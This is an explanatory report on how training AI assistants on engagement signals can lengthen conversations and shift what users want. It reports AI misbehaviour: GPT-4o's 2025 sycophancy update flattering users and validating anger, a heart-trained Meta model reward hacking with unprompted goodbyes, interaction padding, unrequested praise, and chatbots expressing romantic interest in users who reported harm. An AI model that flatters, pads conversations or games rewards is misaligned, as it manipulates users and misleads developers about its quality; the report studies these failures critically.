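# How assistants optimised for engagement can shift what users want away from what they asked for

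## What users ask for, what gets measured, and what can change

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a program that uses a large language model to answer requests in ordinary language. The companies that run assistants record how much people use them, in minutes, messages, sessions or days on which a user returns. These measures are called engagement metrics, and a company can let them influence how the next version of the assistant behaves. One worry is that the assistant will then waste people's time. Another is that it will change what people want from it, until they ask for something other than what they came for. Researchers have studied separate parts of that process, but no study found so far follows the whole process in real users.

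Suppose a job applicant pastes a cover letter into an assistant and asks it to shorten the letter. One version of the assistant returns the shortened letter. The applicant reads it, copies it and closes the window after three minutes. Another version returns the same shortened letter, praises the applicant's experience, asks whether they are worried about the job search, and offers to help with the interview. The applicant answers, and the session lasts fifteen minutes.

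Measured by time spent, the talkative version did five times as well. To judge whether it did better for the applicant, we need to distinguish the applicant's request, behaviour and standard for judging replies. The applicant asked for a shorter letter. This is the explicit task intent, which is what a user asks for in plain words, usually in the opening message. The applicant then stayed and replied, and perhaps tapped a thumbs-up. Such reactions are user signals, as are choices between replies, departures and returns. The applicant's preference is the standard by which they judge a reply at a given time. At first they might judge it by whether the letter is short and nothing important is missing, but after a month of friendly sessions, by whether the assistant is good company. The company that runs the assistant can read the request and log the behaviour, but it has to infer the preference.

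Some tests of assistants avoid that inference by comparing the reply only with the request. The benchmark *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) uses an automated judge to look for tactics that the request didn't call for and that keep a chat going, draw the user back later or make the user rely on the assistant emotionally. Under that rule, the question about worries could count against the assistant even if the applicant welcomed it.

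OpenAI has publicly rejected time spent as a goal for ChatGPT. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) describes success as users leaving having done what they came to do, and adds that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) repeats that the company does not optimise for time spent. However, the 2025 statement also says that OpenAI tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as evidence of usefulness. Return visits are probably a better engagement metric than minutes, but they are similarly ambiguous, since the applicant may come back because the letter was good or because the conversation was pleasant.

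### Stated and revealed preferences

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) defines stated preferences as what users say they prefer and revealed preferences as what their behaviour suggests they prefer. The researchers interviewed 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 who used social media for news. The participants said they wanted high-quality information but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. When the researchers asked them to put together a feed for an imaginary person, they built one that they found better in quality and more satisfying than a feed designed to maximise engagement. The study cannot show how common the gap is, because the researchers excluded people who had none, but it does show that people can recognise the gap in themselves and describe what they would rather have.

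Behaviour can be a poor guide to what users want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) illustrate this in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* with a party guest who eats nearly all of a bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the same behaviour is consistent with the guest hoping that somebody will take it away.

Their mathematical model divides a user into an impulsive self and a reflective self, and treats the reflective self's wishes as the real ones. The user goes through a series of items, such as posts or videos. After each item there is a probability *q* that the reflective self still has something to gain from the session; once it has nothing more to gain, later items have no value to it. Each item also has a probability *p* of catching the impulsive self, in which case the user moves on to the next item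 without considering whether to leave. A user who finds the platform worth visiting therefore consumes, on average, 1/(1 − *q*) items that have value and a further *p*/(1 − *p*) on impulse.

A user with *q* = 0.9 and *p* = 0 and another with *q* = 0.5 and *p* = 8/9 both consume ten items on average. All ten are worth having for the first user, but only two are for the second. If a valuable item is worth 6 units and every item uses time worth 1 unit, the first user has a net gain of 50 and the second a net gain of 2. Even a well-meaning company cannot tell these users apart if it looks only at average session length. Kleinberg and colleagues assume a platform that aims only to improve its users' welfare, so the problem in their model arises without any profit motive, from treating users' behaviour as their preferences.

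Session length can also mislead when users aren't acting on impulse. Raghavan's plain-language summary of the model in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) gives the example of someone looking for a tutorial video. A clear video solves the problem quickly, while a string of confusing ones keeps the person watching for longer and leaves them worse off. Similarly, if an assistant took four attempts to shorten the cover letter, the applicant would send more messages while still wanting only one good letter.

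Stated preferences can also mislead. People may give the answer that makes them look good, which is why Kim and colleagues had participants design a feed for somebody else. A request may also leave out much of what the user wants. The applicant asked for fewer words, but presumably wants the job and might welcome a warning that the letter names the wrong company. The explicit task intent is therefore only partial evidence of the preference, but it has an advantage over the log of minutes because the user chose to state it.

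### How a chat model learns from feedback

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) briefly describes how assistants are usually trained. Developers start with a base model, which has learned to predict text from a very large collection of it. They train it further on examples of good responses, written by people or by other models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, and developers score them using a set of reward signals and update the model to make the highly rated kind more likely. The choice of signals and the weight given to each shape the resulting assistant.

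People cannot rate every response in a process of this size, so developers train a second model to predict the ratings. This is the reward model. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe one that Meta built for its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators read a conversation, compared alternative replies and ranked them by how engaging they were. The reward model gives each reply a score *r*, and training adjusts the scores to reduce the quantity

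−log σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

The function σ turns the difference between two replies' scores into a probability that the annotator picks the higher-scoring one. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. The training loss shrinks as the chosen reply's lead grows, so minimising it gradually fits the reward model to the annotators' preferences. The chat model is then trained to produce replies that the reward model scores highly.

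The question put to annotators matters a great deal. Annotators comparing the plain shortened letter with the version that has praise and a question about worries may well choose the plain one if asked which reply follows the instruction more closely, but they have a reason to choose the other if asked which is more engaging. Changing only this question can produce a different assistant. In each case the score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that the developer optimises in place of what it wants.

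Labels can come from user signals instead of annotators. Nie and colleagues also trained a model to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes of a reply, and used its predictions to help select training examples. On this measure, the applicant who copies the letter and leaves scores zero, as does one who leaves in disgust.

Ratings are also limited by their timing. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for language models that serve users' well-being, points out that ratings usually come from a single session and compare two responses. It argues that these labels favour whatever feels supportive and smooth in the moment, at the expense of later outcomes. The applicant, for example, learns whether the letter worked some weeks after anyone rates it.

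### A/B tests

To find out how users respond to a new version, a developer can run an A/B test, which assigns users at random to the old version or the new one and compares the results. Random assignment should make the two groups alike on average, so a difference too large to be luck must come from the version. Meta's tests typically gave each group 10% of traffic and measured results over a week. Nie and colleagues report two engagement metrics. Breadth is the average share of periods in that week in which a user was active. Depth is the average amount of use among people who used the product at all. The lift is the percentage difference between the groups, so a rise from 10 units to 11 is a lift of 10%.

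This kind of test can shape an assistant even when engagement isn't part of the reward. If a developer trains several versions for helpfulness and releases the one people use most, it is selecting for engagement.

Random assignment gives good evidence that a version caused a change in the measured quantity, but not of what the change meant to the user. *Modeling shopper interest broadness with entropy-driven dialogue policy* (2025) reports an A/B test on real customers that compared ways for a shopping assistant to conduct a conversation and measured engagement by the number of exchanges in a session. The new policy asked more questions before recommending anything, and conversations grew longer. The extra questions may have led to better recommendations or just taken up time, and a count of exchanges is consistent with either. A test that compared average session length would also show no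 difference between the two kinds of user in the earlier example, since both average ten items a session.

OpenAI met a similar problem in April 2025, when an update to its GPT-4o model made ChatGPT flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. The update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal. Before release, OpenAI ran an A/B test that measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns, and the people who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it because users had responded well, and began withdrawing it within days. It later called the launch the wrong decision, because its tests had not included measures that would have revealed the flattery. The episode is good evidence that approval can rise while quality falls. It is not strong evidence that anyone's preferences changed,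 since users may like flattery from the start.

### When a preference has shifted

So far the user has wanted the same thing throughout, and the measurements have failed to capture it. But what the user wants may also change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. In a second version, the developer has trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly, but she is truly content and endorses the assistant, though she would have been horrified at the start.

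A change in a user's standard of judgement that the assistant's behaviour causes is an induced preference shift. The phenomenon at issue here is narrower. It requires that

1. the developer trained or selected the assistant on engagement;
2. the user's standard changed because of that assistant's behaviour;
3. the change leads away from what that same user had been asking for.

The cover-letter case would meet all of these conditions if an assistant selected for producing long sessions taught the applicant to judge replies by their warmth, and the applicant began to neglect the applications and use the assistant for conversation instead. Cases that look similar can fail to meet some of them.

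The applicant might discover that the assistant can check a letter against the job advertisement. A reply that only shortens the text would then seem inadequate. The applicant would expect more and use the assistant more, but if the developer chose this assistant for accuracy, optimising for engagement did not cause the change. Even if the assistant had been built for engagement, the new wish would still serve the applicant's original purpose. Growth in use is therefore weak evidence of a problem. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that the longer people have used ChatGPT, the more frequent and varied their use becomes, which is also what one would expect if they were learning what it can do.

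Or the applicant may spend fifteen minutes with the talkative assistant every time and still judge it by the quality of the letter. This person would gladly take the three-minute version if offered it. The assistant has changed how long the applicant stays, but not what the applicant prefers.

Averages can also make a selection effect look like users drifting away from their tasks. A service may receive fewer practical requests each month because users who came for practical tasks have left, while those who remain want what they always wanted. *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the work-related share of consumer requests to ChatGPT fell from 51.6% in July 2024 to 32.2% in September 2026. The figures exclude enterprise accounts and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, so people who moved their work to either would lower the share even if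 nobody's preferences changed.

The word "because" in the second condition also matters. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) note in *Long-term Measurements* that people's goals shift over months of use for ordinary reasons, such as changes in their lives or surroundings. For example, an applicant who gets the job will stop asking about cover letters.

None of the conditions determines whether a shift is bad. Some people who asked for a letter and stayed to talk will be better off, and will say so. Carroll and colleagues consider it an open question which preferences should take priority when a person's preferences change over time, and Alice's contentment shows why asking her afterwards doesn't answer it.

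### From feeds to assistants

The worry began before chatbots, with recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or products in a person's feed. The suggestion was that such a system might gain more clicks by changing its users than by serving them as they are. Mitchell and colleagues expect chatbots to pose larger risks because they can personalise what they write, remember facts about the user, and lead people to treat them as human.

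A recommender has to pick from items that already exist. Kleinberg and colleagues compare a platform with a vast amount of content to a host who can engineer each chip to make guests eat as much as possible. An assistant is even more like that host, because it writes every reply for one user and can turn that user's last sentence into its next question.

The other difference works in the user's favour. Someone scrolling through a feed seldom says what they are looking for, so the system has little to go on except their behaviour. The applicant typed a request before the assistant had replied, so developers and researchers can compare the rest of the session with what the applicant asked for in their own words. This comparison is cleanest in a first session, because earlier conversations with the assistant may influence what a user asks for in later ones.

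## How engagement becomes a training target

User signals affect an assistant only when a developer uses them to make a decision. The developer can use them to choose which of several draft replies a user sees, which replies the model learns to write, or which finished version is released to everyone. Companies have used them in all three ways, with varied results. One company's chatbots kept people talking for longer, while another's assistant began saying goodbye too often.

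### Picking the reply that keeps people talking

Chai Research runs an app on which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company used its users' behaviour to make these chatbots more engaging. The models are small and old by current standards, but the method is simple and the paper explains it in unusual detail.

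The researchers started with a version of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, that had extra training on novels, because training on ordinary dialogue had produced dull replies. They then needed a reward model that could recognise an engaging reply. Annotators would have been slow and expensive, so the researchers took labels from the app's own logs, which gave them 50 million partial conversations. They tried several kinds of label:

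- **Continuation:** a reply counts as engaging if the user sends at least *K* more messages after it. With *K* = 2, the last two replies in a conversation count as failures and all the earlier ones as successes.
- **Retry:** the app has a button that requests a different reply. A reply counts as good unless the user presses it.
- **Star rating:** the app asks users to rate 5% of replies from one to four stars. A reply counts as good if it gets at least a chosen number of stars.

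The reward model learned to predict the label from a reply and the conversation before it. The researchers left the chatbot unchanged. Each time a user sent a message, the chatbot wrote four candidate replies, the reward model scored them, and the app showed the user the highest-scoring one. This method is called best-of-*N* sampling, here with *N* = 4. Going from four candidates to eight made conversations another 6.9% longer, and going to sixteen made them 13.6% longer, but every doubling doubled the cost of running the chatbot.

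The continuation label has the same weakness as the measure Meta used for its AI characters. The reply with the shortened letter counts as a failure if the applicant copies the letter and leaves, but as a success if they stay to chat. Every conversation has a last reply, so even a perfect conversation adds at least one failure to the training data.

To measure the effect, Irvine and colleagues used mean conversation length, which is the number of messages users send divided by the number of sessions. A few users could dominate this average. On one day in October 2022, half of the app's conversations had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2% had more than 500. The researchers therefore left out conversations of more than 100 messages. They assigned users at random to the chatbot with or without a reward model and usually compared the groups after twelve hours. When a reward model did better than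 the previous best, they ran a longer test on new users, with at least 10,000 in each group. For thirty days they tracked the retention rate, which is the share of users who are still active a given number of days after their first conversation.

The paper's main results are gains of up to 70% in conversation length and more than 30% in retention. Irvine and colleagues write as if longer conversations caused the higher retention, but their thirty-day comparison of three reward models makes that link less clear. The changes below are relative to the same chatbot with no reward model.

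| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations most improved retention the least. Avoiding replies that users rejected improved retention twice as much, though it barely lengthened conversations. In this test, conversation length was a poor proxy for whether people came back, and a signal closer to a judgement of the reply was a better one.

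Explicit ratings were not always better. Users gave four stars to 84% of the replies they rated, so the top rating carried little information. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, well within the margin of error, while one that predicted ratings of at least three stars lengthened them by 9.8%. Knowing which replies annoyed people seems to have been more useful than knowing which ones they liked.

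Conversation length also depends on how quickly the assistant replies. When the researchers added a one-second delay, conversations became 3% shorter, and a two-second delay made them 6% shorter. A faster version of an assistant could therefore look more engaging in an A/B test even if it wrote the same replies.

The Chai experiments are good evidence that a developer can use behaviour logs to increase use of a chatbot, at little expense and without asking users what they want. They are weak evidence about people drifting away from a task, because Chai's users mostly came to be entertained and may have wanted longer conversations. The continuation label is more worrying in an assistant that people use for tasks such as writing cover letters.

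### Training on hearts

Meta ran a similar experiment on its general assistant, Meta AI, whose users can add a heart emoji to a reply. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write replies that would earn more hearts.

Only about 0.1% of replies receive a heart. The researchers chose hearts anyway because a service of Meta's size collects plenty of them, because their meaning is clear, and because they correlated with retention, defined here as a new user still being active in the second week. When a user's share of replies with hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of retention were 8% higher. For the same difference in thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher, and for thumbs-down they were 7% lower.

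For someone who receives ten replies on the first day, 10 percentage points is the difference between giving no hearts and giving one. Han and colleagues adjusted for how many prompts people sent that day and how often they generated images, but people who give hearts may have liked the product more to begin with. The correlation therefore doesn't establish that a model that earns more hearts will bring more people back. The researchers could in principle have trained on retention directly, but they warn that such long-term signals are much harder to model, so they used hearts as a proxy for retention, which was already a proxy for satisfaction.

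The researchers collected a million replies, 100,000 of which had hearts, and trained a reward model to predict the probability that a reply would get one. They then trained Llama 3, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on three rewards at once. One reward model, trained on annotators' comparisons of replies, scored helpfulness, another penalised unsafe replies, and the third predicted hearts. For each prompt, the model wrote four replies, and the researchers used the best-scoring one to update it, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. This procedure changed what the assistant tended to write, whereas Chai's reward model had only filtered what the chatbot wrote.

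Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3 in all three versions. Hearts had a weight of 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in the moderate version and 0.3 in the aggressive version. Meta then ran an A/B test on real users, with at least a million prompts for each version. The moderate version received 9.7% more hearts than the baseline, and the aggressive version received 28% more. Hearts are rare, so this was an increase from about 1,000 per million replies to about 1,100 and 1,280.

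The moderate version's gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from less than 1% to almost 19%. Even that interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent although one person may send many. The aggressive version's 28% gain is much more certain, but its average score from the helpfulness reward model fell by 16%, compared with 4% for the moderate version. Han and colleagues write that the 28% gain came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard to reconcile with the 16% fall they report.

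Most visibly, replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Although the researchers had applied the reward to a general assistant, hearts rose most where people were looking for company, in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

The training also had an unintended effect. People often give a heart as they leave, and in the training data replies containing the word "bye" were twice as likely to have one. The model learned to produce farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" whether or not the conversation was over. The word "bye" appeared in 0.7% of the baseline's replies, 2% of the moderate version's and 2.8% of the aggressive version's. In one conversation, the aggressive version said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. This is reward hacking, in which a model scores well in a way its developers didn't want.

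Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Under Chai's continuation label, a premature goodbye would be among the worst possible replies because it invites the user to leave, but training on hearts made it one of the best. The applicant might have received the shortened letter with a warm farewell and no question about their worries. A reward built from user signals therefore does not necessarily lengthen conversations, because its effect depends on what users are doing when they produce the signal.

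Han and colleagues also used their reward model, with no further training, to score ten earlier versions of the assistant, none of which Meta had trained on hearts. The model scored each version's replies to the same 10,000 prompts, and its average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts that Meta had measured in A/B tests of those versions. Meta could therefore estimate how a new version would affect hearts before any user tried it. The researchers suggest blocking versions that would lose hearts, so even if this user signal were used only as a check, it could shape the assistant by affecting which versions reach the public. They add that the check should be used alongside others for helpfulness, accuracy and safety, because on its own it would give too much weight to a positive tone.

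### Releasing the version people come back to

OpenAI used signals from users to train GPT-4o, which became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024, and to decide which updates to release. The company has described part of this history, and the rest comes from newspaper interviews with current and former employees, many of whom spoke anonymously.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that it withdrew within days because the model had become sycophantic, tending to tell users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changes to memory and the freshness of the data. OpenAI said each change had looked beneficial separately, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first post about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025),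 the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

Newspaper reports describe a longer reliance on such feedback. In the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) write that a shift towards user feedback had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic and had raised the number of daily ChatGPT users. A person who worked on the model called the increase a "'wow' bump".

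*As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, Low's (2025) repost of the longer text of the article, describes the method. ChatGPT showed users two replies side by side, millions of times a day, and recorded which they preferred. OpenAI trained GPT-4o on a distillation of those choices, an approach it called LUPO internally, for "local user preference optimization". Early versions with a lot of this training improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where people vote between two models' answers. According to people who worked on the model, engineers kept using the signals in later updates even though some staff had warned that relying on them too much could make the model unsafe.

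A user's choice between two replies records a judgement, not engagement, and the user can prefer the shorter reply. If the reports are right, though, training on these judgements also increased daily use. *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model*, the Greek outlet To Vima's edition of a later Journal article, reports that people inside OpenAI credited GPT-4o with big jumps in daily users in 2024 and 2025. These insiders' impressions make it plausible that the training raised use. But no published experiment supports them, and ChatGPT was gaining users for other reasons at the time, so we can't use them to estimate the size of the effect.

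Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times and described how the company chose the April update to GPT-4o. Engineers made many candidate versions, each with a slightly different recipe, and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. OpenAI then A/B tested these on some of its users. Four employees said that users preferred the replies of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

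HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. One member said the team had found HH "off" because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user in over-the-top language, but OpenAI released HH anyway.

This account agrees with OpenAI's on the main events, but the two differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both could be true if the discussion never became a formal finding. Only the employees say that daily return counted in HH's favour, although OpenAI has confirmed that its A/B tests covered usage patterns.

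Choosing among candidate versions is the same operation as Chai's choice among four candidate replies, except that it applies to every later conversation. If some candidates happen to do more to prolong conversations, and those candidates bring more people back, one of them will tend to be chosen. Training may also have pushed HH in this direction, since OpenAI had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward before testing the update on users.

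Withdrawing the winning version may not undo earlier choices either. OpenAI went back to a late-March version called GG. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was also among the versions that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called too sycophantic. The company had not wanted to go further back because GG was better than its predecessors at mathematics, science and coding. A simple rollback couldn't remove the flattering changes without also removing these improvements.

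OpenAI says it has since adjusted its training so that user feedback does not carry too much weight. It also promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less agreeable, and after users protested, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It retired GPT-4o in February 2026, when the company said only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose it on a given day.

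### What companies say they optimise for

When OpenAI rejected time spent as a measure of success in August 2025, it also said that it had changed how it uses feedback. It was working on ways to measure whether ChatGPT is useful in the long term, as well as whether people like an answer at first. On the same day, it introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's safety researchers had proposed such reminders months earlier, after a study of heavy users, but that the idea had lapsed, partly because some colleagues thought the study was too small. Even if they came late, the reminders are some evidence that OpenAI was not trying to maximise the time people spent on ChatGPT.

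OpenAI still cared how much people used ChatGPT, however. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the New York Times that in early 2023 the company began tracking how often people used the product, and that this was controversial among staff who cared more about impressive research. According to four employees, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in October 2025 and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Schechner and colleagues report that in December Altman asked staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". An OpenAI spokeswoman told them that the company balances user feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing, so that ChatGPT can become warmer without becoming too agreeable.

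None of this contradicts the August statement, since a one-minute visit and a five-hour visit count the same towards daily users. OpenAI could also meet such a goal by attracting new people or making ChatGPT faster, and setting a target in a memo is different from using it as a reward in training. But the target gives product teams a reason to prefer the version with the higher return rate, and that preference can increase time spent even if nobody measures it.

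Chai's thirty-day test shows how this could happen. A company choosing by retention alone would have picked the reward model that combined continuation with the absence of retries, and its users' conversations would have become 16.8% longer. Some lengthening was to be expected, because that model rewarded continuation. The second choice, a reward model trained on retries alone, lengthened conversations by only 3.6%. How much choosing by retention favours long sessions therefore depends on which models are being compared. If people come back to an assistant because it finishes their tasks quickly, choosing by retention could make sessions shorter. OpenAI's statement has no figures that would show whether sessions in ChatGPT become longer or shorter as a result.

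The Washington Post's *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* reports that Musk championed a metric called "user active seconds" in meeting after meeting as he pressed to make the company's chatbot, Grok, more popular. The metric measures in fine detail how long people spend with the product. A team whose owner keeps asking about it has an obvious reason to favour versions of the chatbot that increase it, though this doesn't establish that the metric influenced Grok's training.

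Advertising has also changed OpenAI's incentives. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* explains that advertisers can pay for views or clicks, so more use can mean more revenue. The incentive is weaker with a flat monthly subscription, because extra messages cost money to answer and bring in no more revenue unless they help to keep the subscriber. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* reflects that cost in its terms for free users, who can opt out of ads if they accept fewer free messages a day. OpenAI's advertising principles repeat that it does not optimise for time spent, and also state that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers and that user trust comes before revenue. The incentive is not evidence that OpenAI has broken these commitments, but it makes it more important that outsiders can check them, which they can't do from a statement of principles.

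Some recent changes to ChatGPT work against longer conversations. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports that a new default model, introduced in May, avoids unnecessary follow-up questions when people ask for casual advice. In the cover-letter example, that would remove one reason the applicant kept talking. The same model draws on more of the user's past chats and files, and on their Gmail if they have connected it. This should save people from repeating themselves, but it may also give them a reason to return to ChatGPT instead of a competitor without this information, even if the competitor's replies are just as good.

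Minutes of use are becoming a less informative measure because assistants increasingly work while the user is elsewhere. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) describe tasks that run on a schedule, respond to a new email, or continue on a website after the user has stepped away. An assistant that spends an hour on a job application may take up one minute of the applicant's time. Return rates become harder to interpret too. Free users can schedule up to three tasks, each of which can run once a day. Someone who sets up a daily list of vacancies might open ChatGPT every morning to read it. On a dashboard, these visits could look like daily approval, even though the person made only one decision, weeks earlier.

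## How conversations grow beyond the original request

If the applicant sends twelve messages about the cover letter, they may be glad of the session or regret it, depending on why it went on so long. The letter may have been hard to shorten, or the assistant may have kept cutting the wrong paragraph. The applicant may also have become curious about how employers read such letters, or felt rude leaving while the assistant was still asking questions.

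A short session can also be misleading. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), participants who answered an assistant's clarifying questions before it replied spent less time checking the reply, wrote fewer follow-up requests, and more often accepted the reply unchanged, even when it contained an error. Yet they reported higher satisfaction. An applicant who answered two sensible questions about the job might end the session early, happy with a letter that omits something they asked to keep.

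### How time can rise while value falls

The model by Kleinberg and colleagues, with its impulsive self and reflective self, gives a precise account of how time and value come apart. As before, *q* is the chance that the reflective self still has something to gain after an item, and *p* is the chance that an item catches the impulsive self. If a useful item is worth *v* on average and every item takes up time worth *W*, the expected length of a session, *T*, and its expected net value, *S*, are:

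*T* = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

*S* = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The second term of *S* is the loss from time spent on impulse, which the reflective self can foresee. If *S* would be negative, the user stays away, and both quantities are zero.

In an example where *q* = 0.8, *v* = 3 and *W* = 1, the company raises only *p*, the pull on impulse. The reflective self always gets five useful items, worth 10 after subtracting the time they take.

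| Pull on impulse (*p*) | Items consumed on impulse | Session length (*T*) | Net value (*S*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | (user stays away) | 0 | 0 |

From the first row to the fourth, sessions become almost three times as long, but their value falls by 90%. The longest session the user will tolerate has fifteen items and a net value of zero. A company that tracked only session length would see steady improvement until its users suddenly quit.

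Longer sessions can also be good for the user. Suppose the session doubles from five items to ten because the assistant has more to offer, raising *q* to 0.9 while *v* stays at 3 and *p* at 0. The net value then doubles from 10 to 20. If the session instead reaches ten items because *p* has risen to 5/6, the net value falls to 5. It also falls to 5 if impulse plays no part but the assistant gives less help in each item, with *q* at 0.9 and each item worth only 1.5. An assistant that delivered the shortened letter one paragraph at a time might have this effect.

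Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, if the content that maximises session length is worse for the user than the best available content, it must either pull harder on impulse or keep the reflective self interested for longer while giving it less per item. They also prove that if nothing on offer has much pull on impulse and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising session length comes close to maximising value. Many cases will lie in between. Friendlier replies, for example, might be both more valuable and harder to leave. The net value could then rise with friendliness up to a point and fall beyond it, while sessions kept getting longer.

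A company could look for signs of whether users stay in a conversation because it is useful or on impulse. A reminder to take a break gives them a chance to reflect and leave. Users who are still getting something useful will mostly carry on, so if many leave straight after a reminder, they were probably staying on impulse. Another warning sign is a change to the assistant that makes sessions longer while fewer people choose to start one.

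The user's standard is the same in all these calculations, and only the company's content differs. The reflective self wants no more at the end of the session than at the start. Longer sessions, even ones the user regrets, can therefore happen without any shift in preferences. Kleinberg and colleagues leave habit formation, which could change the user, to future work.

### Offers, praise and affection

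The basic model describes a feed in which the next item arrives automatically. In a chat, the user has to write something to continue, which should interrupt an impulse. An offer at the end of a reply weakens this protection because the user can accept it by typing "yes".

Kleinberg and colleagues extend their model to screens that show several options for what to consume next, and an assistant's closing offers resemble such a screen. If each option has its own chance of catching the impulsive self, the chance that at least one of them does is

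1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

If one offer has a 20% chance of drawing the applicant in, three such offers have a 49% chance. More offers also make it more likely that one is useful, so the best number for the user may be more than one. In the cases that Kleinberg and colleagues calculated, the number that maximised session length tended to be higher than the number that was best for the user. They also constructed an exception, in which users who feared getting drawn in became choosier and left sooner.

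*The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), which examines how users perceive manipulative behaviour in language models, calls superfluous offers "interaction padding". In its example, a software engineer wants help with a faulty Python function. The assistant asks whether to fix the fault or only explain it, and whether to rewrite the whole function, instead of simply fixing the problem. Another example combines an offer with praise. A user asks the assistant to guess their IQ from past conversations, and the assistant calls the result impressive before offering to explore ways to "optimize your cognitive strengths".

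A question is useful rather than padding if the answer would change the help the user gets. For example, the assistant may need to know whether a job applicant is writing to a British or an American employer, and asking could save several rounds of correction.

Unrequested praise is common in some models. *EUDAIMONIA* tested 26 models on 969 opening messages taken or rewritten from real ChatGPT conversations. Many of the messages were small talk or concerned personal development. On average, the models' replies failed 54% of the checks for flattery. The researchers included only checks that at least one of three older models had failed, so this is not the rate in ordinary use. The newest models do better on the benchmark as a whole, which covers nine kinds of behaviour. The lowest overall failure rate fell from 27.2% for a model released in April 2026 to 13.8% for one released in September.

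Some of these behaviours appear only later in a conversation. The same researchers collected 229 conversations in which ChatGPT's first reply had passed every check but a later reply had failed one. When they had 16 models continue these conversations, even the best failed 20.1% of the checks, partly because each check now covered several replies. Testing only the first reply can therefore miss these behaviours.

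*EUDAIMONIA* counts behaviours but does not measure whether they make conversations longer. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this, using 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 users who reported that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. A language model labelled each message for features such as romantic interest or claims that the user's ideas had great significance. The researchers estimated how many more messages would follow, allowing for how far through the conversation each message came. After a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. Conversations also tended to last longer after the chatbot ascribed grand significance to the user or their ideas, which it did in 37.5% of its messages.

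Moore and colleagues acknowledge that affection may have kept these users talking, or that people may simply become affectionate during long conversations. The 19 people reported harm, so they do not represent ordinary users, especially those with a small request such as shortening a cover letter.

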